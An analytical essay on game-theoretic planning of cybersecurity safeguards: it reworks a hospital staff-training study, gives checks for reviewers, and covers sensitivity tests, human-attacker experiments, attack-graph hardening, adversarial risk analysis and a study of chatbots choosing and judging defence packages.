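The study's definition of the game includes level 0, but its input tables leave it out. The published gains are consistent only with simulated games that also left it out. With level 0 included, the Nash plan's gain over twice-yearly courses would have been 66% instead of 34.48%.

The missing row, for no training, has a cost of 20 for an attack on IT staff, 25 for clinical staff and 20 for administrative staff. The attacker still picks clinical staff. Doing no training therefore costs 25, compared with 47.5 for the yearly course and 50 for tests, so the Nash plan in all four games is to do nothing.

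Providing no training also costs less than the published plans against the other two attackers. Against the Weighted attacker, it costs 21.4 on average, compared with 25.0 for the yearly course and 27.1 for tests. Against the Opportunistic attacker, the costs are 21.7 for no training, 28.5 for the yearly course and 30.7 for tests.

This result follows from counting one unit of staff time as equal to one unit of loss. The study doesn't justify that exchange rate, so the result doesn't mean that hospitals shouldn't train their staff.

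### What an hour of training is worth

The exchange rate is easier to study once the table counts time correctly. As with the invented firm, every column should include everybody's training time. The yearly course then takes 1 + 30 + 10 = 41 units of time, twice-yearly courses take 82 and monthly courses take 492. Tests take 41, videos 82 and games 164.

Let w be the weight on one unit of time. Against an attack on clinical staff, the costs of the course are:

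- no training: 25
- once a year: 17.5 + 41w
- twice a year: 12.5 + 82w
- every month: 7.5 + 492w.

Going from twice a year to every month saves 5 in losses and takes another 410 units of time, so it is worthwhile only if 410w < 5, or w < 0.012. Going from once to twice a year is worthwhile if 41w < 5, or w < 0.122. The yearly course is better than nothing if 41w < 7.5, or w < 0.183.

For training on deceptive messages, games are worse than videos at any weight, because they leave a higher loss and take more time. Videos cost 10 + 82w, which is less than 25 if w < 0.183. Tests cost 20 + 41w and are never the best choice, since they beat videos only when w is above 0.244, and by then no training is better still. The advice for each safeguard on its own is therefore:

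| Weight on staff time | Awareness course | Training on deceptive messages |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.012 | Every month | Videos |
| 0.012 to 0.122 | Twice a year | Videos |
| 0.122 to 0.183 | Once a year | Videos |
| Above 0.183 | None | None |

The published study counts each group's time only in its own column, which would make the limits for the course 0.017, 0.167 and 0.25. They are higher because this method counts only the clinical staff's 30 units out of every 41.

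In a hospital with 10 IT, 300 clinical and 100 administrative employees, one unit of time is one session for 10 people. If losses are measured in thousands of dollars a year, a weight of 0.183 means $183 per unit, or about $18 per person per session. Yearly training is worthwhile only if a session costs less than that per person. The limit falls to about $12 for twice-yearly training and $1.22 for monthly training. At $50 an hour, a ten-minute session costs $8.33 per person, so the hospital should hold it twice a year. An hour-long session costs $50, so it isn't worth holding even once a year.

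These limits depend on the assumed losses and efficacies. Doubling all the asset values would double the limits. An efficacy of 0.1 for the yearly course, in line with the San Diego field trial, would lower its limit from 0.183 to 0.061. A hospital would need its own figures, but it could use the limits to see how precise those figures have to be. If its estimates of w all fall between 0.02 and 0.1, for example, the advice about the course doesn't change.

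### Why the plan never mixes

No weight leads to a mixed plan, except at the exact thresholds where two levels are equally good for the defender. Clinical staff carry the largest remaining loss at every level of both safeguards. With no training, the loss is 25 for clinical staff and 20 for each of the other two groups. With monthly courses, it is 7.5 for clinical staff, 4 for IT staff and 6 for administrative staff. Adding the same time cost to every column can't change this order, and the published method widens the gap because clinical staff have the most training time.

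The attacker therefore never has a reason to switch targets, and mixing can't help.

An extra option would change that. Suppose the hospital could also give the yearly course to clinical staff only, which takes 30 units of time instead of 41. With w = 0.15, the two ways of running the course cost:

| | Attack on IT staff | Attack on clinical staff | Attack on administrative staff |
|---|---|---|---|
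| Yearly course for everybody | 19.15 | 23.65 | 20.15 |
| Yearly course for clinical staff only | 24.5 | 22 | 24.5 |

Training only clinical staff makes the other groups better targets, so the attacker now has a reason to switch. Under the Nash plan, the hospital always trains clinical staff and trains everyone else as well with probability 5/12, at a cost of at most 22.7. The best single level costs 23.65, so mixing saves about 4%. The saving is small, but this version of the case requires game theory to solve, whereas the published version can be solved by comparing a few numbers.

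### The advice to buy the low level of both

For the budget step, Panda and colleagues recommend the yearly course together with tests at budgets of both 40 and 100. They don't list purchase prices, but they plot the costs of eight candidate packages on an axis that runs from about 5 to 15. Every package is well within both budgets, so the recommendation had to be the same at both.

Four of the eight candidates tie for the best result. Panda and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to the small size of the case. A more specific explanation is that a game with two or three levels returns the same plan as a game with one level, so the price list contains duplicate entries. Two identical entries for each safeguard would give four identical packages that combine both safeguards. They write that the method breaks ties by choosing the cheapest package, but the software takes the first one it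 finds.

The search does not include staff time, so any affordable safeguard that removes some loss is worth adding under it. If the budget covers both safeguards, the search will always select both.

The recommended package is also weak on the study's own inputs. The course and the tests together take 82 units of staff time, exactly as much as videos alone. Multiplying the shares of loss that get past each safeguard, as Panda and colleagues do, gives:

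| | IT staff | Clinical staff | Administrative staff | Total loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly course and tests | 9.75 | 14 | 11.2 | 34.95 |
| Videos alone | 6 | 10 | 8 | 24 |

Videos alone protect every group better for the same amount of time. They might cost more to buy, but the budget is 100 and packages cost around 15 or less, so price seems unlikely to rule them out. The search never included them because the games had already removed every level except the lowest.

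Correcting the separate games doesn't fully solve the problem. At w = 0.15, the solution to the course game is one session a year, and the solution to the deceptive-message game is videos. Doing both leaves a loss of 7 on clinical staff and takes 123 units of time, for a total of 25.45, slightly worse than the 25 for no training. Videos alone do better, at 22.3, because the course has much less loss left to remove once the videos are in place.

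### Later tools for hospitals

Panaousis, who co-wrote the hospital training study, later helped build a larger tool, described in *Automated Cyber and Privacy Risk Management Toolkit* (Gonzalez-Granadillo, Menesidou and colleagues, 2021). The tool solves a safeguard game for each of 171 measures in the catalogue, splits the budget among 20 groups of measures, and then searches for the best package within each group. Unlike the hospital training study, it judges a package by its weakest target.

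Splitting the budget among groups of measures first can exclude the best overall package, for instance when one group deserves most of the money. The accepted manuscript of Panda and colleagues contains unfinished notes on how to divide an overall budget among the groups.

Gonzalez-Granadillo and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a test system built from some of the equipment used at a Spanish hospital, with a budget of €20,000. Their example of its advice is to collect all malware alerts in one place. They don't compare this with other ways of spending the money, so the demonstration shows that the software runs but not that its advice is good.

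*Cyber Hygiene Methodology for Raising Cybersecurity and Data Privacy Awareness* (Argyridou, Nifakos and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with the hospital training study, bases training on risk scores instead of a game. Four groups of employees at three European health care organisations answered a 28-question survey. For each group and type of risk, a probability score was multiplied by an impact score, each from 1 to 5. A result of 20 or more calls for monthly or weekly training at beginner level, and 5 to 9 calls for training once or twice a year at advanced level. Below 5, the organisation only rewards good behaviour.

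The rule is easy to follow, and everybody in a group gets the same treatment, so it doesn't depend on secrecy. But it doesn't count staff time, and it bases the probability score on the number of survey responses, which is weak evidence of how likely an attack is. Argyridou and colleagues leave a repeat survey after the training to future work, so they don't yet know whether the method improves anything.

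### Checks for a reviewer

The hospital case took a few pages of arithmetic to check. A reviewer can apply the same checks to any study that recommends safeguards on the basis of a game:

1. Ask for the probabilities. Panda and colleagues report percentage gains but no probabilities for any of their four games, which hides the fact that nothing is mixed.

2. Recalculate at least one result for each attacker. Against the Opportunistic attacker, the cost table gives gains over the Cautious defender of 24.0%, 83.2%, 13.2% and 52.7%, all within a percentage point of the published figures. Against the Weighted attacker, it gives 18.6%, 81.1%, 5.0% and 47.7%, where the paper has 15.1%, 80.44%, −2.1% and 44.79%. The gap of seven points in the game with tests and videos is too large to be sampling error over 25,000 attacks. If the simulation had followed the printed rule, the one case where the Nash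 plan lost would have been a win.

3. Check the averages. The Nash plan's four gains over the Weighted defender, when both face the Weighted attacker, are 7.34%, 70.25%, −2.25% and 32.29%. Their average is 26.9%, but the paper has 28%, which is the average if the minus sign is dropped.

4. Compare the reported risk with the risk of doing nothing. The three groups' losses without training add up to 65, so no package can leave more than that. The chart of candidate packages has a risk axis running from 100 to 175. It may include staff time. The table entries add up to 85.5 for the yearly course and 92 for tests, or 177.5 for both, which would roughly fit. If that is what the chart shows, the recommended package has the highest total cost of all the candidates.

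5. Add two rivals to every comparison: no safeguard, and the single level with the lowest worst-case cost. A Nash plan that only beats rules nobody would use hasn't shown much.

6. Vary the exchange rate between money and staff time, and ask where the advice changes. A study that reports one plan at one unexplained rate leaves out the information a manager needs most.

7. Look for a budget at which the advice changes. If the cheapest and the most expensive packages both fit, the budget step hasn't been tested.

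8. Trace the most important efficacy back to its source, including its direction. The high efficacy of videos rests on an experiment in which video training at work helped to predict who falls for deceptive attacks. But in that experiment's fitted model, people who had received such training had 43% lower odds of spotting an attack. This doesn't prove that videos do harm, since employers may train the people who need it most. It also doesn't support an efficacy of 0.6.

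## Testing a plan against other attackers, wrong inputs and simpler methods

Most numbers in a cost table remain estimates after a reviewer traces them to their sources. An analyst who can't improve an estimate can still calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the advice.

Panaousis and colleagues tried a mild version of this on their firm of about 30 people, shifting the main weights in its profile by 0.05. Changing the weight on data loss from 0.8 to 0.75 or 0.85 altered the recommended package for at most three consecutive budget levels. Similar changes to the weights on indirect costs did not alter the recommendations. The profile originally gave equal weight to current and future threats. Changing those weights to 0.55 and 0.45 altered the advice on administrator account control and data loss prevention at budgets between 13 and 17, while the opposite change had no effect.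 That range includes the budget of 17, at which they argue at length against buying password management.

These tests left the efficacies and prices alone, although they are probably less reliable than the weights.

### Uncertain efficacies and prices

Fielder, König and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments*, tested those inputs on a case with 10 safeguards and 13 weaknesses. They replaced each efficacy with a bell curve centred on the expert's figure. They also made prices uncertain and penalised any package that turned out to exceed the budget. Each entry in the cost table then becomes a probability distribution over possible losses, and the method ranks these distributions directly instead of averaging them first.

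They solved the case at five budgets, with uncertainty from 0% to 25%. With 5% uncertainty, the recommended package stayed the same at every budget. It changed at one budget with 10% uncertainty, at four with 15%, and at all five with 20% and 25%. The expected damage changed little. At budgets of 15 and above, average damage was between about 13 and 22 on a scale from 0 to 100, and uncertainty changed it by at most 1.

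The packages had a lot in common, which helps to explain this. Safeguards 1 and 3 are in every recommended package, and safeguard 2 is in every package at budgets of 15 or more. The rest of the money goes to safeguards that can more or less replace each other. Fielder and colleagues suggest treating the common part as a base that any organisation should start from. (Their printed base for a budget of 25 has safeguard 4 at level 4, but every package at that budget has it at level 3.)

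This result is less reassuring than it looks. The test scatters errors evenly around the expert's figures, so an overestimate for one safeguard tends to cancel an underestimate for another. Real errors may all be in the same direction, as the San Diego trial suggests for training. The test also appears to compare the best package under uncertainty with the best package without it, but a buyer needs to know how much worse the original package would do if the inputs were wrong.

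### Finding where a plan flips

An analyst can answer that by hand for a small game. They change one input at a time, solve the game again, and record the range over which the plan keeps using the same levels and the extra cost of staying with the old plan at each end of that range.

The invented firm's plan gives everybody one training session a year with probability 11/17 and four with probability 6/17, at a cost of 28.1. Assuming that four sessions never work less well than one, the results are:

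| Input | Estimate | Range in which the firm mixes one and four sessions | Extra worst-case cost of the old plan at the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in accounts | 40 | 32 to 84 | 1.6 | 22.3 |
| Expected loss in sales | 30 | 14.3 to 37.5 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| Efficacy of one session, accounts | 0.25 | 0 to 0.40 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Efficacy of one session, sales | 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
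| Efficacy of four sessions, accounts | 0.75 | 0.475 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Efficacy of four sessions, sales | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Cost of an hour of staff time | $50 | $20 to $133 | 0 | 0 |

The loss in accounts can double before the firm stops mixing, but the right probabilities change a lot within that range. At a loss of 84, the old plan costs 53.3, compared with 31 for the best plan. Recording only the point where the firm stops mixing would miss this. The price of staff time, by contrast, can stay a rough guess.

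Another use of the table is to find a possible remedy, which is to give everybody four sessions. This costs at most 31 for any accounts loss up to 84. That is 2.9 more than the Nash plan costs if the estimate of 40 is right, which seems reasonable if nobody is sure of the estimate.

Changing one input at a time doesn't catch errors with a common cause, such as an expert who is too optimistic about training in general. If all four efficacy estimates are too high by the same factor, the firm should give everybody four sessions when the true figures are between 38% and 48% of the estimates, one session when they are between 25% and 38%, and none when they are below 25%. So as training gets less effective, the firm should first do more of it and then much less. An error this large is plausible, since the San Diego result is about 13% of the efficacy that Panda and colleagues assumed for monthly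 training.

### What a cautious plan leaves unclaimed

A zero-sum plan's guarantee holds against any attacker who doesn't find out which level is in place, but it can fail if the inputs are wrong. The invented firm's plan makes attacks on accounts and sales equally costly to the firm, so the firm gains nothing when an attacker chooses badly between them. Against attackers who always go for accounts, four sessions would cost 20, which is 8.1 less than the Nash plan. Against attackers who always go for sales, one session would cost 26.5, which is 1.6 less. Under the Nash plan, the defender benefits from a mistake only if the attacker picks a target that is never attacked in equilibrium. In the earlier example with three targets, the Nash plan costs 42.9 against an attack on A or B but only 38.6 against an attack on C.

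A firm with some evidence about its attackers can take a small risk to get part of this. An even split between one and four sessions costs 26.25 if the attacker picks accounts and 28.75 if the attacker picks sales. The firm risks 0.66 to gain 1.84.

### People in the attacker's seat

The hospital study tested its plans against simulated attackers who followed fixed formulas. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested theirs against people. In their experiments, 218 people played 2,960 games in which pirates guarded three of eight doors and the player tried to pick an unguarded one. Players knew the payoffs of both sides. Before choosing, they saw either no earlier rounds, 5 rounds, 20 rounds or the exact guarding probabilities. Each point was worth 15 cents, and students in the main experiment earned $13.09 on average.

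The researchers compared several ways of setting the guards' probabilities:

- The optimal Stackelberg plan assumes that the attacker finds the single best door and breaks ties in the defender's favour.
- The maximin plan limits the worst expected loss over all doors.
- The uniform plan makes every choice of doors equally likely.
- A method called COBRA allows for two human failings. The attacker may pick any door worth within 2.5 points of the best one, and an attacker who has seen few rounds partly assumes that the guards treat all doors alike.

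When players were shown the exact probabilities for the first of four payoff tables, the optimal plan lost an average of 2.19 points a game, while one version of COBRA lost 0.33. The optimal plan would have gained 0.39 points if players had chosen one particular door, but they chose it in only 12.5% of games. The defender lost 4 or 5 points when players chose some of the other doors. With the third payoff table and the exact probabilities again shown, the optimal plan beat all the others in the main comparison, although COBRA later beat it with different parameters.

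The fourth payoff table was zero-sum, so the optimal plan, the maximin plan and COBRA without its allowance for limited observation were identical. Adding that allowance gave significantly better results when players had seen 5 rounds, but no benefit when they had seen 20 or knew the probabilities. Human error therefore doesn't endanger a zero-sum safeguard plan, and the defender can sometimes do better by allowing for it.

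A plan is risky if it depends on a precise guess about what the attacker wants. The invented firm's plan against the thief who earns half as much per dollar from sales has this problem, because it makes accounts barely more attractive than sales. Raising the probability of one session from just above 1/37 to 0.2 makes accounts worth 14 to the thief, compared with 10.8 for sales. The firm then pays 22.5 instead of 20.3 when the thief chooses accounts, but its plan no longer relies on the thief calculating payoffs to the second decimal place.

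The experiments used students choosing doors for small payments, not criminals choosing companies, so the exact sizes of these gains mean little for a security budget. Jain, Yin and colleagues, in *Addressing Execution and Observation Error in Security Games*, point out that a defender may not carry out the recommended probabilities exactly. If 5 instead of 6 of every 17 people at the invented firm attend four sessions, the worst case rises from 28.1 to 28.8.

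Security forces at Los Angeles airport and the US air marshals already use such plans, but those plans schedule people, who can move the next day. There is much less evidence for safeguard plans. The studies of Nash plans by Panaousis, Fielder, Panda and their colleagues test the plans on the models that produced them. None compares losses at organisations that followed a plan with losses at organisations that didn't.

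### Fixed packages over an attack graph

A safeguard game treats an attack as one step, but many break-ins need several. An attack graph shows a break-in as points joined by arrows. Each point is something the attacker controls, such as a router or a workstation, and each arrow is a step with a probability of success. Safeguards lower the probability on particular arrows. The attacker takes the route with the highest overall chance of success, and the defender picks the affordable package that makes this chance as low as possible. The package is fixed and the model assumes the attacker can see it, so nothing has to stay secret.

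*Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support* (Zhang and Malacaria, 2025) gives a small example with a database as the target. Four safeguards cut the attacker's chance of success on the steps they cover to 40%, 50%, 20% and 10% respectively, and the defender can afford two. The best choice is the first and third, which limits the attacker's overall chance of success to 40%. The third and fourth are the strongest individually, but together they leave one route through the router completely open.

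Buczkowski, Hankin and Malacaria (2022), in *Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph*, built a tool called CySecTool around this method and applied it to the control system of a medium-sized utility. The tool lists the best package at every budget. These are some of the results, with costs in the study's own units:

| Package | Direct cost | Indirect cost | Chance of success on the likeliest route |
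|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Low cost | 269 | 898 | 0.05 |
| Medium cost | 1,124 | 1,230 | 0.025 |
| High cost | 1,505 | 1,868 | 0.01 |
| Everything at the highest level | 2,042 | 2,028 | 0.005 |

The low-cost package costs 13% of the full price and removes about four-fifths of the risk. It does this largely through measures that inconvenience staff, who lose remote control of the plant and have to log in with physical keys. A close alternative has a 15% lower indirect cost and an 8% higher risk. A manager can weigh that trade-off without game theory, and it is easier to discuss than a set of probabilities.

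Buczkowski and colleagues set the starting chance of each attack step by counting the recorded cases in a public catalogue that used the technique and dividing by ten. This measures how popular a technique is, not how often it works, and the efficacies are the analysts' opinions, so the risk figures are not real probabilities. Buczkowski and colleagues say someone still needs to compare the tool's decisions with those of practitioners.

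A fixed package like this is the better choice when attacks take several steps, or when safeguards stay in place for years and outsiders can see them.

Zhang and Malacaria also tested how fixed packages cope with wrong efficacies. They generated random attack graphs and let the true strength of every safeguard vary by up to 50% either side of its estimate. On graphs with 50 points in five layers, the average risk over 1,000 random cases was:

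| How the defender chose the package | Average risk |
|---|---|
| Minimise the product of the risks over 500 sampled cases | 0.062 |
| Use the middle estimate for every safeguard | 0.071 |
| Assume the worst for every safeguard | 0.100 |
| Choose at random within the budget | 0.300 |
| Buy the strongest safeguards, ignoring their position | 0.418 |

Allowing for uncertainty with the first method cut the risk by between 5.8% and 11.6%, depending on the type of graph. This is useful, but ignoring where the safeguards are did far more harm than misjudging their strength. Assuming the worst about everything was also counterproductive, because it distorts the comparison between safeguards.

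### Money left over

Sometimes the best package costs less than the budget because no other safeguard would lower the chance of a successful attack on the likeliest route. Panaousis and colleagues break ties by price, so they would stop there. Zhang and Malacaria (2023), in *Keep spending*, argue for continuing to spend. In one of their examples, eight safeguards cost 1 each and the budget is 8, but the optimal package contains only six. It leaves out two internal firewalls, which protect other routes.

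Their method solves the game, sets aside the safeguards already bought, and solves again, requiring the attacker to use at least one new step. It repeats this until the money or the safeguards run out. They acknowledge that the extra purchases don't help against an attacker who always finds the best route, but people often don't find it.

Errors in the efficacy estimates are a second reason to buy more safeguards. In an example from the 2025 paper, the plan based on the middle estimates uses two safeguards, although the budget covers three. If the first turns out to be weak, the attacker's chance of success is 0.78, but adding the third as a backup lowers it to 0.455. Extra safeguards also take up staff time, so an organisation should count this indirect cost before spending the rest of its budget.

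### Adversarial risk analysis

In adversarial risk analysis, the defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible goals and resources, works out what each possible attacker would do, and chooses the defence with the best average result, without solving for an equilibrium.

Suppose the invented firm believes that a thief makes a dollar from each dollar it loses in accounts, and somewhere between nothing and a dollar from each dollar it loses in sales, with all values equally likely. If everybody gets four sessions, an attack on accounts is worth 10 to the thief and an attack on sales is worth up to 21. The thief prefers accounts when the rate for sales is below 10/21, which has a probability of 48%. The firm's expected cost is therefore

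0.48 × 20 + 0.52 × 31 ≈ 25.8.

The Nash plan costs 28.1 against the same thieves, so a fixed level does better than the mix here. But the saving depends on the belief about the thieves. If every thief targets sales, four sessions cost 31.

When the beliefs are more complicated, the analyst can draw thousands of imaginary attackers at random and count what they choose. The approach can also cover decisions that safeguard games leave out. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) includes insurance alongside safeguards. Rajala's master's thesis at Aalto University, *Integrating Adversarial Risk Analysis in Cyber Resilience Assessment* (2026), applies the method to two small firms. A water utility chooses protection and insurance against floods of internet traffic, and a nursing home chooses among login checks, device monitoring, backups and insurance against ransomware.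 The nursing home's model also includes its response after an attack.

Rajala found that choosing the parameters and doing the computation were both considerable challenges. The method is still worth trying for a firm that has seen real attacks or is deciding whether to insure. A firm that would have to invent its beliefs about attackers is probably better off with the zero-sum game, which doesn't require them.

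### Asking a language model

A manager could also give the whole problem to a chatbot. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) tested this with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They wrote seven attack graphs based on real incidents, including ransomware and attacks on shop payment systems, and set three or four budgets for each, making 27 cases. They asked the models to pick the affordable package that minimised the attacker's chance of success, then compared the choices with the computed optimum.

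On the first four graphs, which had between 6 and 15 points, all four models came close to the optimum. On the other three, which had up to 30 points and 44 routes, the gap between the models and the optimum was clear. Part of this gap may exist because the models were given only ratings such as "high effectiveness, low confidence", while the optimiser used numbers that the researchers had assigned to those ratings.

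The models did worse as judges. Four models (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1) rated anonymous packages from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent). On average, the optimum scored 4.82, the models' own packages between 4.29 and 4.63, and a deliberately poor package 1.76. That ranking is sensible overall, but Claude's packages scored the lowest of the four models' despite having the lowest computed risk. The judges underrated them mostly on the larger graphs.

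Small changes to the prompt did a lot of damage:

- When the researchers labelled the poor package "optimal defender", its score rose from 1.76 to 3.44, and it beat the real optimum in 26% of comparisons. When the prompt also asked for numerical scores and didn't mention risk reduction, it won 71%.
- On the payment-system graph, with numerical scoring, the judges preferred a package built around a well-known type of card encryption, although it didn't cover the routes in the graph very well.
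- Without the graph and the names of the safeguards, the judges gave their highest score, 5.42, to the package that simply bought the strongest safeguards. Hiding only the names made little difference.

The models did much better when the researchers asked them to write a program to solve the problem. On 36 random graphs with 10 to 90 points, every program found the optimum whenever it finished within 25 minutes. ChatGPT's program ran out of time on one graph and Gemini's on seven. The best two programs took about eight times as long as a specialised solver on large graphs, which hardly matters for a decision that an organisation makes once a year.

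OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, so the size of these errors is probably out of date. The precautions are still worth taking because they require little effort. A manager who wants a language model's help should ask it for a program instead of a package, and run that program on a small case with a known answer. Before asking a model to compare plans, the manager should remove labels such as "Nash" and "optimal".
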